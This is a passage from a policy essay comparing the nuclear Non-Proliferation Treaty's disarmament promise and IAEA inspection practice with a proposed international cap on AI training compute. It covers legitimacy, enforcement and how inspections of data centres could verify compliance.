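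On the benefit standard, a cap is legitimate if it leaves the restricted countries better off, but that depends on what it is compared with. An unequal cap with generous access might be better for Kenya than no agreement and worse than an equal cap with the same access. The supplier will prefer the first comparison, while Kenya may well ask why it shouldn't get the better deal. Since an unequal cap wouldn't restrict the most dangerous training runs, most of Kenya's benefit would have to come from access, and that access would have to last. Promises made in exchange for restraint can be broken. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, which Russia broke in 2014 and again in 2022. Nye (2022) still argues that all countries gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from arsenals of their own.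 That may be true on average, but an average gain does little for a country whose assurances failed.

The third standard is whether a regime treats states as equals, which need not mean giving them all the same permissions. Bass defends rules that keep dangerous things from most people, such as letting only licensed doctors prescribe morphine, as long as the rules reasonably serve public safety and aren't arbitrary. He rejects the argument that one country's bomb entitles another to one. But he thinks existing nuclear states are obliged to move towards disarmament, for many of the same reasons that other states shouldn't get the bomb.

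Anyone who qualifies can get a doctor's licence, but no country can become one of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states by behaving well. A cap could work like the licence, letting a developer in any country exceed 10²⁴ FLOP after passing the same safety tests. Few countries would have the chips to use this exemption, so its effect would still be unequal, but the reason for granting it would apply to everyone. As with the proposed international laboratory, though, the exemption makes sense only if somebody knows how to train such models safely. If nobody does, the United States and China would have to stop training them too.

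Tannenwald argues that unequal rules can be legitimate if they have a principled basis and are temporary, and that the end "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". To meet this standard under a cap, the exempt states would have to name a date or a technical condition that would end their exemption, and let someone else judge whether the condition had been met. Article VI of the NPT sets no date for disarmament and appoints no one to judge progress towards it.

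## What the nuclear powers promised in Article VI, and what followed

In Article VI, a single sentence, the treaty's parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for "general and complete disarmament", which would also eliminate most conventional forces. The vague deadline "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, so disarmament has no deadline.

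Article VI requires every party to the treaty to pursue disarmament negotiations, so the duty is formally equal. Kenya has the same obligation as the United States, though Kenya has no warheads to give up.

"Good faith" has some legal content. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that states obliged to negotiate must make the talks meaningful, which they fail to do if one of them insists on its own position without considering any change. A state that refused all talks, or attended only to stall, would therefore probably break Article VI, while a state that bargained honestly but reached no agreement would not. Lawyers disagree about what else good faith requires, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal study, calls the exact scope of the obligations uncertain.

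The article also doesn't say how many warheads a country may keep, and it provides for no inspectors to count them. A government accused of breaking its promise can answer that it is still negotiating, or would be if its rivals were willing.

### How the promise lost its force

Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva between 1965 and 1968, in a committee of eighteen nations that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. India and Sweden wanted other countries to give up the bomb only if the nuclear powers agreed to specific steps, such as ending nuclear tests and the production of bomb material. The two superpowers and Britain replied that insisting on this would make any treaty impossible (Harries 2015, *Disarmament as Politics*). The superpowers' identical drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which states a treaty's aims without creating firm duties.

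A month later the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed an article on it. His text appears in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967). It would have bound "each nuclear-weapon State" to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" and to arrive at agreements on a list of subjects, including a test ban, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the liquidation of all stockpiles. Castañeda admitted that even this would be an "imperfect obligation", because it carried no sanctions. The American delegate Adrian Fisher spoke next and explained why the United States had just decided to build a missile defence system.

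Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, finds from American documents that Washington and Moscow took up the Mexican text mainly to win support from countries that feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". But the American delegation disliked the phrase "all speed", because other governments might later use it to "charge nuclear powers with failure". Fisher opposed a list of measures because the superpowers could not agree on one. In an October 1967 telegram, the US Department of State proposed a version that dropped both and replaced "each nuclear-weapon State" with "Each of the Parties".

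The negotiators also dropped verification. In September, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's memorandum *Current NPT Issues* had warned that a disarmament article would inevitably raise the subject and would be "non-negotiable". The October telegram still included a call for "verifiable" agreements. The Soviet delegates thought the word might make other countries suspicious, and an important purpose of the article was "to make points" with those countries. The Americans settled for "effective measures".

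The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968) shows Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, listing what had been dropped and asking for two modest additions to Article VI, the phrase "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". The superpowers accepted both. Myrdal also asked what would happen if a later review found progress unsatisfactory, and suggested that a blatant failure might entitle other parties to leave.

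According to Harries, the superpowers refused to make that an explicit ground for withdrawal. The treaty instead provided for conferences every five years, which can debate the nuclear powers' record but can't order them to do anything. British officials had planned to tell West Germany that such reviews would let other countries "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear" states, but Harries points out that nobody had worked out how to carry out the threat.

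Most governments signed anyway, because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they resented the inequality. Castañeda thought that demanding specific disarmament measures would amount to opposing the treaty's existence. India did not sign. IDSA records that India's objections included the lack of a time limit for eliminating arsenals, and that India described the disarmament pledge in Castañeda's words, as an imperfect obligation without sanctions.

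Several American allies also disliked the inequality. The West German chancellor and the Italian delegate objected to a permanent treaty, and the negotiators limited its first term to 25 years. This gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, since they could decide in 1995 whether the nuclear powers had done enough to deserve an extension.

### After the treaty became permanent

In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. In return the nuclear powers agreed to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996, to seek an early ban on producing material for bombs, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. They finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force. They have never seriously begun negotiating the ban on bomb material. China tested a nuclear device within days of the 1995 conference, and a month later France announced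 that it would resume testing in the Pacific.

Harries considers the extension a clear gain for security, because every country could now count on its neighbours' restraint indefinitely. But it also made an uneasy compromise permanent, and countries without nuclear weapons had given up their best bargaining tool in return for another set of promises.

The 2000 review conference produced the most ambitious of these promises. The nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to thirteen practical steps. One called for a treaty on bomb material within five years, which did not happen. Another called for preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and bringing START II, an American–Russian agreement on long-range weapons, into force. The United States left the missile defence treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

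The 2010 conference adopted an action plan with 64 items, 22 of them on disarmament. An early draft would have called a conference in 2014 to consider a roadmap for eliminating nuclear weapons within a set period, but the nuclear powers had that removed. The remaining commitments with dates were mostly duties to report, so a government could comply in 2014 by reporting that it had done little.

Frustration with this record helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it bans nuclear weapons for all its parties. It came into force in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't bind the governments whose weapons prompted it. A compute cap that the United States and China declined to join would have the same defect.

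### Article VI in court

In 1996 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges split evenly on the main question but held unanimously that states must both pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. This was more than the negotiators of 1968 had been willing to accept, since even Myrdal had conceded that a legal duty to reach agreement would hardly be feasible. Advisory opinions are not binding, though, and the nuclear powers did not treat this one as changing their duties.

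In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sought a binding judgment by filing cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general authority over such disputes, and the other six did not consent to be sued. Of these three, only Britain was bound by Article VI, because India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT. Against those two, the Marshall Islands had to argue that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, imposes a duty to negotiate.

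In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three governments could not have known that the islands opposed their conduct in particular. The judges voted 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8 to 8 in the British one, which the president decided with a casting vote. The islands could in principle have sent Britain a formal complaint and sued again, but in February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the court's authority over disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agreed to be sued.

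A separate case against the United States failed in the American courts. The appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges could not enforce Article VI, partly because the president and Congress decide when and how to negotiate. A compute cap would be easier for judges to apply, since they could ask whether a company had trained a model above a certain size. But a foreign government would still need a court with authority over the United States or China, and Britain showed how easily a state can withdraw that authority when it faces an awkward case.

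### The warheads, and the defence

In Article VI of the NPT, the parties promised to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date," but the race went on for another two decades. The world had roughly 39,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 by 1986.

The total has since fallen to a little over 12,000, and most of the remaining warheads are American or Russian. Burr says those two countries have cut their arsenals by 85 percent from Cold War levels. These cuts are the main part of the nuclear powers' case. They also argue that Article VI obliges them to negotiate but leaves the outcome open, that the duty falls on all parties, and that they can't disarm while rivals threaten them. The American lawyer Christopher Ford, who later ran non-proliferation policy in the first Trump administration, made the textual argument in detail in 2007.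 Ford pointed out that negotiators had tried and failed to tie the treaty to specific disarmament measures, and he argued that critics therefore shouldn't read those measures back into it.

Ford is right about the drafting, and an 85 percent cut is far more than a government would make for show. But it is harder to credit Article VI for the cut, because the large reductions came with the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both had other good reasons to make them. They made some by agreement and others on their own. Countries without nuclear weapons also object that the nuclear powers are spending heavily on new missiles, submarines and warheads meant to last for decades. China has nearly doubled its arsenal since 2020, to at least 600 warheads.

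### New START and the conference of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had a deadline, numerical limits and inspections, all of which Article VI lacks. It gave each side seven years from 2011 to get down to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles or counted against heavy bombers, and both met the treaty's limits on time. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.

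The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and that Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Russia had offered to respect the limits for one more year, and Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider this at the NPT review conference that spring.

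That conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had, but all three failed mainly over issues other than Article VI. The immediate cause in May was a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, and Iran, which American and Israeli forces had attacked, refused to accept it. The main dispute in 2015 was over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was over the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied.

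The 2026 text was still weak on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was dropped between the first and final drafts, including references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to New START, criticism of expanding arsenals, and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Many countries wanted a commitment to resume negotiations urgently, but the final draft called for "constructive dialogue" instead. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously, as well as the Iran war.

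Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, even as they quarrelled in public. The American delegate said that all five had duties under Article VI and that Washington had therefore proposed talks among them. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest. The joint work on the draft suggests that rivals may still cooperate to avoid binding commitments.

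### Whether the broken promise cost cooperation

In 1968 the British minister Fred Mulley told the Geneva committee that without some progress on disarmament the treaty "will not last". If he meant that countries would leave, he was wrong. The arsenals grew for eighteen years, but the treaty now has 191 parties by the UN's count. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, for reasons that had little to do with Article VI.

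A weaker version of the claim, that countries might stay in the treaty but do less to support it, is harder to dismiss. They might refuse stricter inspections, for example, or vote against sanctions on a state that cheats. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined this "linkage" argument in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 2012/13. He separated the ways in which disarmament might influence other governments and assessed how plausible each was and what evidence supported it, but did not run a statistical test. Disarmament might satisfy a government's sense of fairness, or help officials who oppose a national bomb win arguments at home. It might also backfire by worrying allies that rely on American nuclear protection. Knopf expected a modest positive effect overall. Few governments would decide whether to build a bomb based on Article VI, but more might consider it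 when deciding how far to help with enforcement.

Matthew Kroenig tested the link statistically in a 2016 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*. He compared the size of the American arsenal over time with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave them sensitive help, and how governments voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no relationship between arsenal size and any of these. This counts against the idea that each American cut brings cooperation abroad, but the test has limits. The American arsenal is the same size for every country in a given year, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than country-year entries. The biggest cuts also coincided with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which changed much else that governments cared about. And a count of warheads doesn't measure whether other governments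 thought the United States was keeping its word.

Two other studies help explain why the treaty survived. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that joining the NPT made states less likely to pursue the bomb, even after they accounted for states with no interest in the bomb being more willing to join. Using case studies and interviews, Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in *The Hegemon's Toolkit* (2022) that governments close to the United States tended to accept new non-proliferation rules quickly, and that Washington won over many of the others with diplomacy, inducements and pressure. Neither study suggests that members waited to see whether Article VI was working, which fits Nye's view that most of them were thinking about their neighbours.

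Brazil is the clearest case of a country tying new restrictions to disarmament. Its 2008 national defence strategy declared that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. The main restriction at issue was an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. Brazil has still not signed one. But about 140 countries have brought one into force without waiting for disarmament, and Brazil had another reason to limit access, which was to protect its enrichment technology.

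The events of 2010 offer a rough test. In April the United States and Russia signed New START, and in May the review conference reached agreement for the first time in ten years. In June Brazil and Turkey voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran. Any goodwill they felt because of New START did not decide their votes. Russia, which had gained something concrete from the treaty, voted in favour.

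Diplomats make stronger claims than the researchers do. After the 2026 conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" and said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their side regardless. Some governments have reasons other than fairness to say this. Harries notes that several of the states pressing hardest for disarmament in the 1960s also wanted to keep a nuclear option open, and that states that want to weaken the treaty can still use such advocacy as cover. Even so, Harries advises the nuclear powers not to test whether these governments are bluffing, because resentment can build until governments act against their own interests.

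On this evidence, the nuclear powers have lost a little help from other countries by failing to fulfil Article VI, but the treaty has survived. A compute cap might be more fragile. Countries in the NPT still benefit from their neighbours not having the bomb, even when the superpowers break their promises. If the United States and China ignored a compute cap, the other members would have much less reason to stay.

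### Article VI beside a compute cap

An immediate numerical cap on training would fix several of these faults. The table compares Article VI with New START and with the cap in the MIRI draft agreement.

| | Article VI | New START | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | every party, to negotiate | United States and Russia, to reduce | every party, to stay under the cap |
| Date | none for disarmament | seven years from 2011 | once the ban takes effect |
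| Measure | none | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run |
| Inspection | none | up to 18 visits a year | declared chip sites, supervised training |
| Penalty | none | none beyond the other side's response | chiefly loss of access to chips |
| Exit | three months' notice, as for the whole NPT | three months' notice; expired in 2026 | a year's notice, with large clusters given up or disabled |

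The first improvement is that training limits largely remove the argument about motives. Under Article VI, no one has ever been able to show that a state was in breach just by pointing to a warhead. Under the training limits, if inspectors find that a company in Texas has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP outside the supervised exceptions, the United States is in breach, regardless of whether American officials were negotiating in good faith or thought China was behaving badly.

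A single date of entry into force would also require an American laboratory to stop its large training runs on the same day as a Brazilian one.

The penalty, losing access to chips, is still weak where it matters most. It would hurt Brazil badly but would hardly deter the United States, which controls much of the supply. New START worked without a formal penalty because each side could respond in kind. Under a training cap, China could likewise respond to an American breach by resuming its own training. Brazil couldn't, so it would depend on the United States and China to punish each other's breaches.

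A numerical limit may also fail to last. New START had numerical limits, a deadline and inspections, but the inspections stopped, then one party stopped cooperating, and finally the treaty lost its legal force. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes American officials warning that a country could legally come close to building a weapon within the NPT, then withdraw and finish it quickly. A state that kept its chips while under a training cap would be in a similar position. The MIRI draft's rule about disabling clusters during the notice period is a sensible response if it can be enforced against a departing superpower.

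### If the suppliers' limits come later, or can move

An AI agreement would repeat the worst defects of Article VI if supplier states restricted others first and promised to restrict themselves later. The United States already controls chip exports, so this could happen without anyone planning it. Other countries might accept the training cap in exchange for chips while American and Chinese companies got a transition period to finish work in progress.

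Even a short transition would lengthen the time other countries need to catch up. Suppose they accept a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run now, while the leading companies may continue for two years. If the leaders' largest run starts at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fivefold a year, it reaches 5 × 10²⁸ by the time they stop. Assume also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the leaders stopped at once, a country at the cap would need 6.9 years to match their best model (ln 2,000 / ln 3). If they stopped after two years, it would need 9.8 years from that day (ln 50,000 / ln 3), or nearly twelve from the day it signed.

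A transition period with a fixed end would still be better than Article VI, because everyone would know when the leading states were late. The agreement could enforce the date by ending the other parties' duties automatically if those states missed it. India and Sweden wanted something close to this in the 1960s, but the superpowers said it would make a treaty impossible, and Washington and Beijing might say the same now. The other countries would then have to decide whether an unconditional promise to stop in two years was worth more than the promise of 1968. A phased inspection system needs a similar date, which Miotti's treaty lacks.

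The United States and China could also start the cap on time and later raise it. Britain's nuclear stockpile is a small example. In 2010 Britain promised to reduce it to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it alone decided to raise the ceiling to 260, and no other NPT party could prevent it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to agree before raising the cap, which protects each against the other. It wouldn't protect other countries if both governments decided that their companies had waited long enough. The five nuclear powers' joint editing in 2026 suggests that such an agreement is plausible.

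A higher cap would apply to everyone, but countries with fewer chips would take much longer to reach it. If the two governments raised it to 10²⁷ FLOP, a country with 50,000 H100s, about the quota Washington offered middle-tier countries in January 2025, would need 19 months to complete a run of that size. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could do it in under six days if it used them all together.

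The amendment rule could make the cap easier to lower than to raise. The United States and China could keep the power to lower it quickly, which they might need if algorithms improved faster than expected, while any increase would also require a majority of the other parties. Those parties would then have the kind of leverage over the leading states that the NPT's members without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995.

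## Inspecting the leading states: the nuclear precedent of voluntary offers

If the United States and China accepted a compute cap, other countries would want proof that they were keeping to it. The NPT requires no inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, but these states let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites under voluntary-offer safeguards agreements. The first offers were a direct reply to the charge of discrimination, and their record shows how far leading states can answer it by accepting inspections on their own terms.

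### The complaint from allied industries

In 1967 several American allies with growing nuclear industries objected to the draft treaty's inspection article. They feared that inspectors would interrupt work and learn trade secrets at German or Japanese plants while leaving American competitors alone.

A declassified U.S. State Department history records some of their arguments. Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO, called the Soviet draft of the article discriminatory. The Italian official Roberto Gaja said that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Gaja also worried that France, which did not intend to sign, might escape inspection and therefore attract nuclear investment. Japan's delegate reported that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and feared that the Soviet Union could demand inspection of every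 facility.

Inspecting every country would have answered the complaint, but the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials thought insisting on universal inspection would block the article. As a way around this, Canada's representative said Canada would reconsider its objection if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept inspection of their own peaceful nuclear work.

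On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves", and offered to open all American nuclear activities to international inspection, except those with direct national security significance. The offer included power reactors owned by private utilities. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Carter (1978) explained in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate* that Johnson had wanted to show that inspections would not put any country at a commercial disadvantage. The American agreement did not come into force until 1980.

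### How a voluntary offer works

Under a voluntary offer, a nuclear-weapon state gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian facilities. The IAEA inspects only the facilities it selects from the list, and it may select none. The state may later withdraw nuclear material from inspection, or take a facility off the list, if it follows the agreed procedure. Countries without nuclear weapons have none of these choices. They must declare all their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that the declared amounts are correct and that nothing is missing.

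The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) gives three considerations for choosing a site to inspect. The state may have signed another agreement that requires inspection there. The site may be a good place to test new methods or equipment. Inspectors may also save money by checking material before the state exports it to a country where they would have to check it anyway.

These inspections have little to do with catching the host state in a breach, because the NPT allows the host to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA learns little about British bombs by inspecting a British enrichment plant, but it may be able to track uranium that Britain sells abroad.

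### Ten facilities in five countries

The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) lists the facilities under IAEA inspection in each of the five states in 2024. It also compares how far their additional protocols let inspectors visit other places.

| | First offer agreement in force | Facilities under inspection in 2024 | Access to other places under the additional protocol |
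|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | one storage site | similar to that in countries without nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | 1978, replaced in 2020 | one enrichment plant, two storage sites | limited |
| France | 1981 | one enrichment plant, one reprocessing plant, one fuel factory | limited |
| Russia | 1985 | one storage site | none |
| China | 1989 | one power reactor, one enrichment plant | none |

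The American offer is the broadest on paper. It has long listed more than 200 facilities, but inspectors were working at only one. France had 17 eligible facilities, and the IAEA selected three. Inspectors made ten visits there in 2024, totaling 61 person-days. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also inspects France's civilian nuclear material, so these figures understate the scrutiny of the French industry. Britain's nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections. The IAEA does not publish inspection counts for each of the five states.

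In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities worldwide, at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. The ten facilities in the nuclear-weapon states made up about 0.7 percent of the places inspected. Visits to the French and British sites made up about 1.5 percent of the activities. If each of the four sites in China, Russia and the United States received as many visits as the average British site, all five countries would account for about 3 percent of the activities.

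The five nuclear-weapon states have more than half of the world's nuclear power reactors, but only one of those reactors, in China, was under IAEA inspection. India, which never joined the NPT, had 16 facilities under inspection in the same year. Pakistan had ten, as many as the five nuclear-weapon states combined.

The IAEA showed no sign of expanding its work in the five nuclear-weapon states. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, counts ten facilities selected for inspection there in 2023. The IAEA has reason to economise. It spent about €162 million from its regular budget on verification that year, and reported that its funding had not kept up with the growing number of facilities it must inspect elsewhere. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2025. Sending inspectors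 to hundreds of American and Chinese reactors would have taken them away from countries where they might find a forbidden weapons programme.

### What inspectors can conclude

In 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 countries that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". To reach this conclusion, it compares a country's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and other information, and looks for signs of secret nuclear work anywhere in the country. This can take many years. Morocco's additional protocol came into force in 2011, but the IAEA first drew this conclusion for the country in 2024.

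For the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA concluded only that material under inspection in the ten selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". In its statement for 2023, the agency added that no material had been withdrawn from the selected French, Russian and British facilities, but it gave no such assurance for China or the United States.

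Inspectors can confirm that a particular British store holds the plutonium its operator declared, but they can't determine how much material Britain has outside the selected sites, or whether a site it left off its list is civilian. Their findings, though accurate, therefore can't show that a nuclear-weapon state is keeping a promise about its nuclear programme as a whole.

### Whether the offers eased the complaint

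The first reactions were favorable. The West German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls", and Italy's president welcomed it at once. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger sent a cordial letter, though he did not expect the Soviet Union to follow. But on 6 December, four days after the speech, Grewe still wanted an assurance that inspections would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory.

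West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan in 1976. The offers were only part of the settlement, but they probably helped, since they gave these governments an answer to give their industries. The European countries also won a role for Euratom in their inspections, and Japan held out for terms as good as the Europeans had.

The offers may also have had a slower effect on Moscow. American arms control officials predicted in 1967 that inspections elsewhere would pressure the Soviet Union to accept some itself. In 1985 it accepted them for a few civilian facilities.

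Some states still complained of discrimination. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept the same comprehensive inspections as everyone else. A smaller group, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, has asked those states to open more facilities to inspection to reduce the discrimination. Its members include Germany, Japan and Canada, which all raised the issue in 1967.

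These countries have good reason to consider the offers largely symbolic. Johnson wanted to show that American companies would bear the same burden as their competitors, but a company that is only listed bears almost none of it. More inspections of American reactors would do little to make the treaty fairer, though, because the United States could still build bombs elsewhere. A compute cap would be different, because inspectors would be checking a limit that the United States had itself accepted.

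### Two data centres out of fifty

Suppose a country accepts the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and has fifty large data centres, each with 50,000 H100s. Its government copies the nuclear model and lists ten of the centres as eligible for inspection. Inspectors choose two and find nothing wrong. Assume that a visit always reveals a forbidden training run in progress, though detecting one is a difficult technical problem.

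The inspectors have shown that two data centres, 4 percent of the total, were complying when they visited. They have also learned a little about the other eight on the list. If one of the ten had been breaking the cap, the inspectors would have had a 20 percent chance of finding it, provided the government didn't know which two they would choose.

They have learned nothing about the forty unlisted sites, where a government would cheat if it wanted to. Running its chips at 40 percent of their peak rate, any of these sites could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 14 hours, or a run a hundred times larger in about two months.

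The table shows the chance that a single round of visits reaches the site of a forbidden run while it is under way.

| Arrangement | The government hides the run where it likes | A company hides the run at a random site, without the government knowing |
|---|---|---|
| The state lists ten sites and inspectors choose two | 0% | 4% |
| The state declares all fifty and inspectors choose two at random | 4% | 4% |
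| The state declares all fifty and inspectors choose ten at random | 20% | 20% |
| Inspectors are always present at all fifty | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, the government could also take one of the two chosen sites off its list and start a forbidden run there. Inspectors using the IAEA's wording would report that the chips at the selected sites had stayed within the cap or been withdrawn as the agreement allowed. The report would be true, but other countries would still not know whether the government was keeping to the cap.

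### Turning the offer into verification

The first change would be to make the state declare every large data centre and the number of chips in each. Inspectors could check whether the declaration was complete by comparing it with chipmakers' sales records. If the records showed that three million H100s had entered the country and the fifty declared sites held 2.5 million, half a million would be missing, enough for ten more data centres of the same average size. Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites.

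Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that an IAEA inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules. In 1967, the American official Philip Farley had already argued that the inspection article would add little assurance because it covered only declared facilities.

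Inspectors, not the state, would also have to choose which sites to visit, at short notice and partly at random. If they visited ten of the fifty sites every month, choosing at random each time, they would have a 93 percent chance of visiting a site that broke the cap all year (1 − 0.8¹²), but only a 36 percent chance of catching a two-month run (1 − 0.8²). A 14-hour run would usually be over before they arrived. They would therefore need reliable records of what the chips had done, or a permanent presence at the largest sites.

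Finally, the state could not be free to withdraw a site from inspection. The owner could only move chips to another declared data centre or scrap them while inspectors watched. A company could still close a building, but the chips inside would remain in the accounts.

Together these changes would allow a conclusion about the whole country, similar to the one the IAEA draws for Morocco. They would be intrusive, but states have accepted comparable demands before. Baker points out that nearly all countries disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections countries already accept, or less.

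The superpowers accepted much stricter inspections once there were limits on their own arms to verify. Wasil and colleagues describe the system under START I, the American–Soviet arms reduction treaty of 1991. Each side could inspect suspect activities at short notice. It could also keep inspectors around the clock at certain facilities, where they examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. In 1967, the Soviet Union had refused any inspection of its civilian reactors, when it had little to gain from agreeing. The 1991 treaty gave it access to American missile sites in return for the same access to its own.

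Under an equal cap, the United States and China would have reason to inspect each other thoroughly, as Washington and Moscow did under START I, but this might not satisfy other countries. Washington and Moscow discussed compliance in private, and everyone else had to rely on what they chose to reveal. A country such as Brazil would need inspectors who reported to all the parties. Otherwise it would have to take Washington's and Beijing's word that both were keeping to the cap.

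The IAEA's method for planning inspections would suit a compute cap better than the voluntary offers would. For a country without nuclear weapons, IAEA analysts identify each route the country could take to obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long it would take. They direct the most inspections to the shortest routes and the most sensitive material. Under *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA plans to extend the latest version of this method to more countries without nuclear weapons, and only later to assess its use in the five nuclear-weapon states.

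Under a compute cap, the countries with the most chips would have the shortest routes to a forbidden training run. A country with a 50,000-chip data centre could exceed the cap in 14 hours, while a country without a large cluster would first have to buy or smuggle one. Inspectors who followed the IAEA's logic would therefore spend most of their time in the United States and China, whereas nuclear inspectors spend most of theirs in states without nuclear weapons.

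Neither the United States nor China is likely to open every large data centre to inspectors on the first day. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and giving it powers that let governments close its gaps quickly. The voluntary offers grew too slowly to be a good example. For a state with fifty large data centres, a list of ten could still be a reasonable start if the agreement already set the date by which the state must declare the other forty.

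## Checking a cap where private firms run the largest clusters

Under START I, American and Russian inspectors visited missile bases owned by each other's governments, but companies own most of the machines that a compute cap would limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the capacity in large AI machines rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025.

The biggest owners of AI chips are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which tracks both chip ownership and individual building sites, expected five American data centres to reach a gigawatt of power during 2026: Amazon's in Indiana (built for Anthropic), xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Microsoft's near Atlanta, Meta's in Ohio and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so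 a gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 of them. At 40 percent of their peak rate, they would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in an hour.

Often one company owns a site and another uses it. In Abilene, one company constructed the buildings, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI trains the models, so an inspector might need all three to cooperate. In China, the main owners include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and state-owned telephone companies. Outsiders know much less about their individual sites because these owners publish little.

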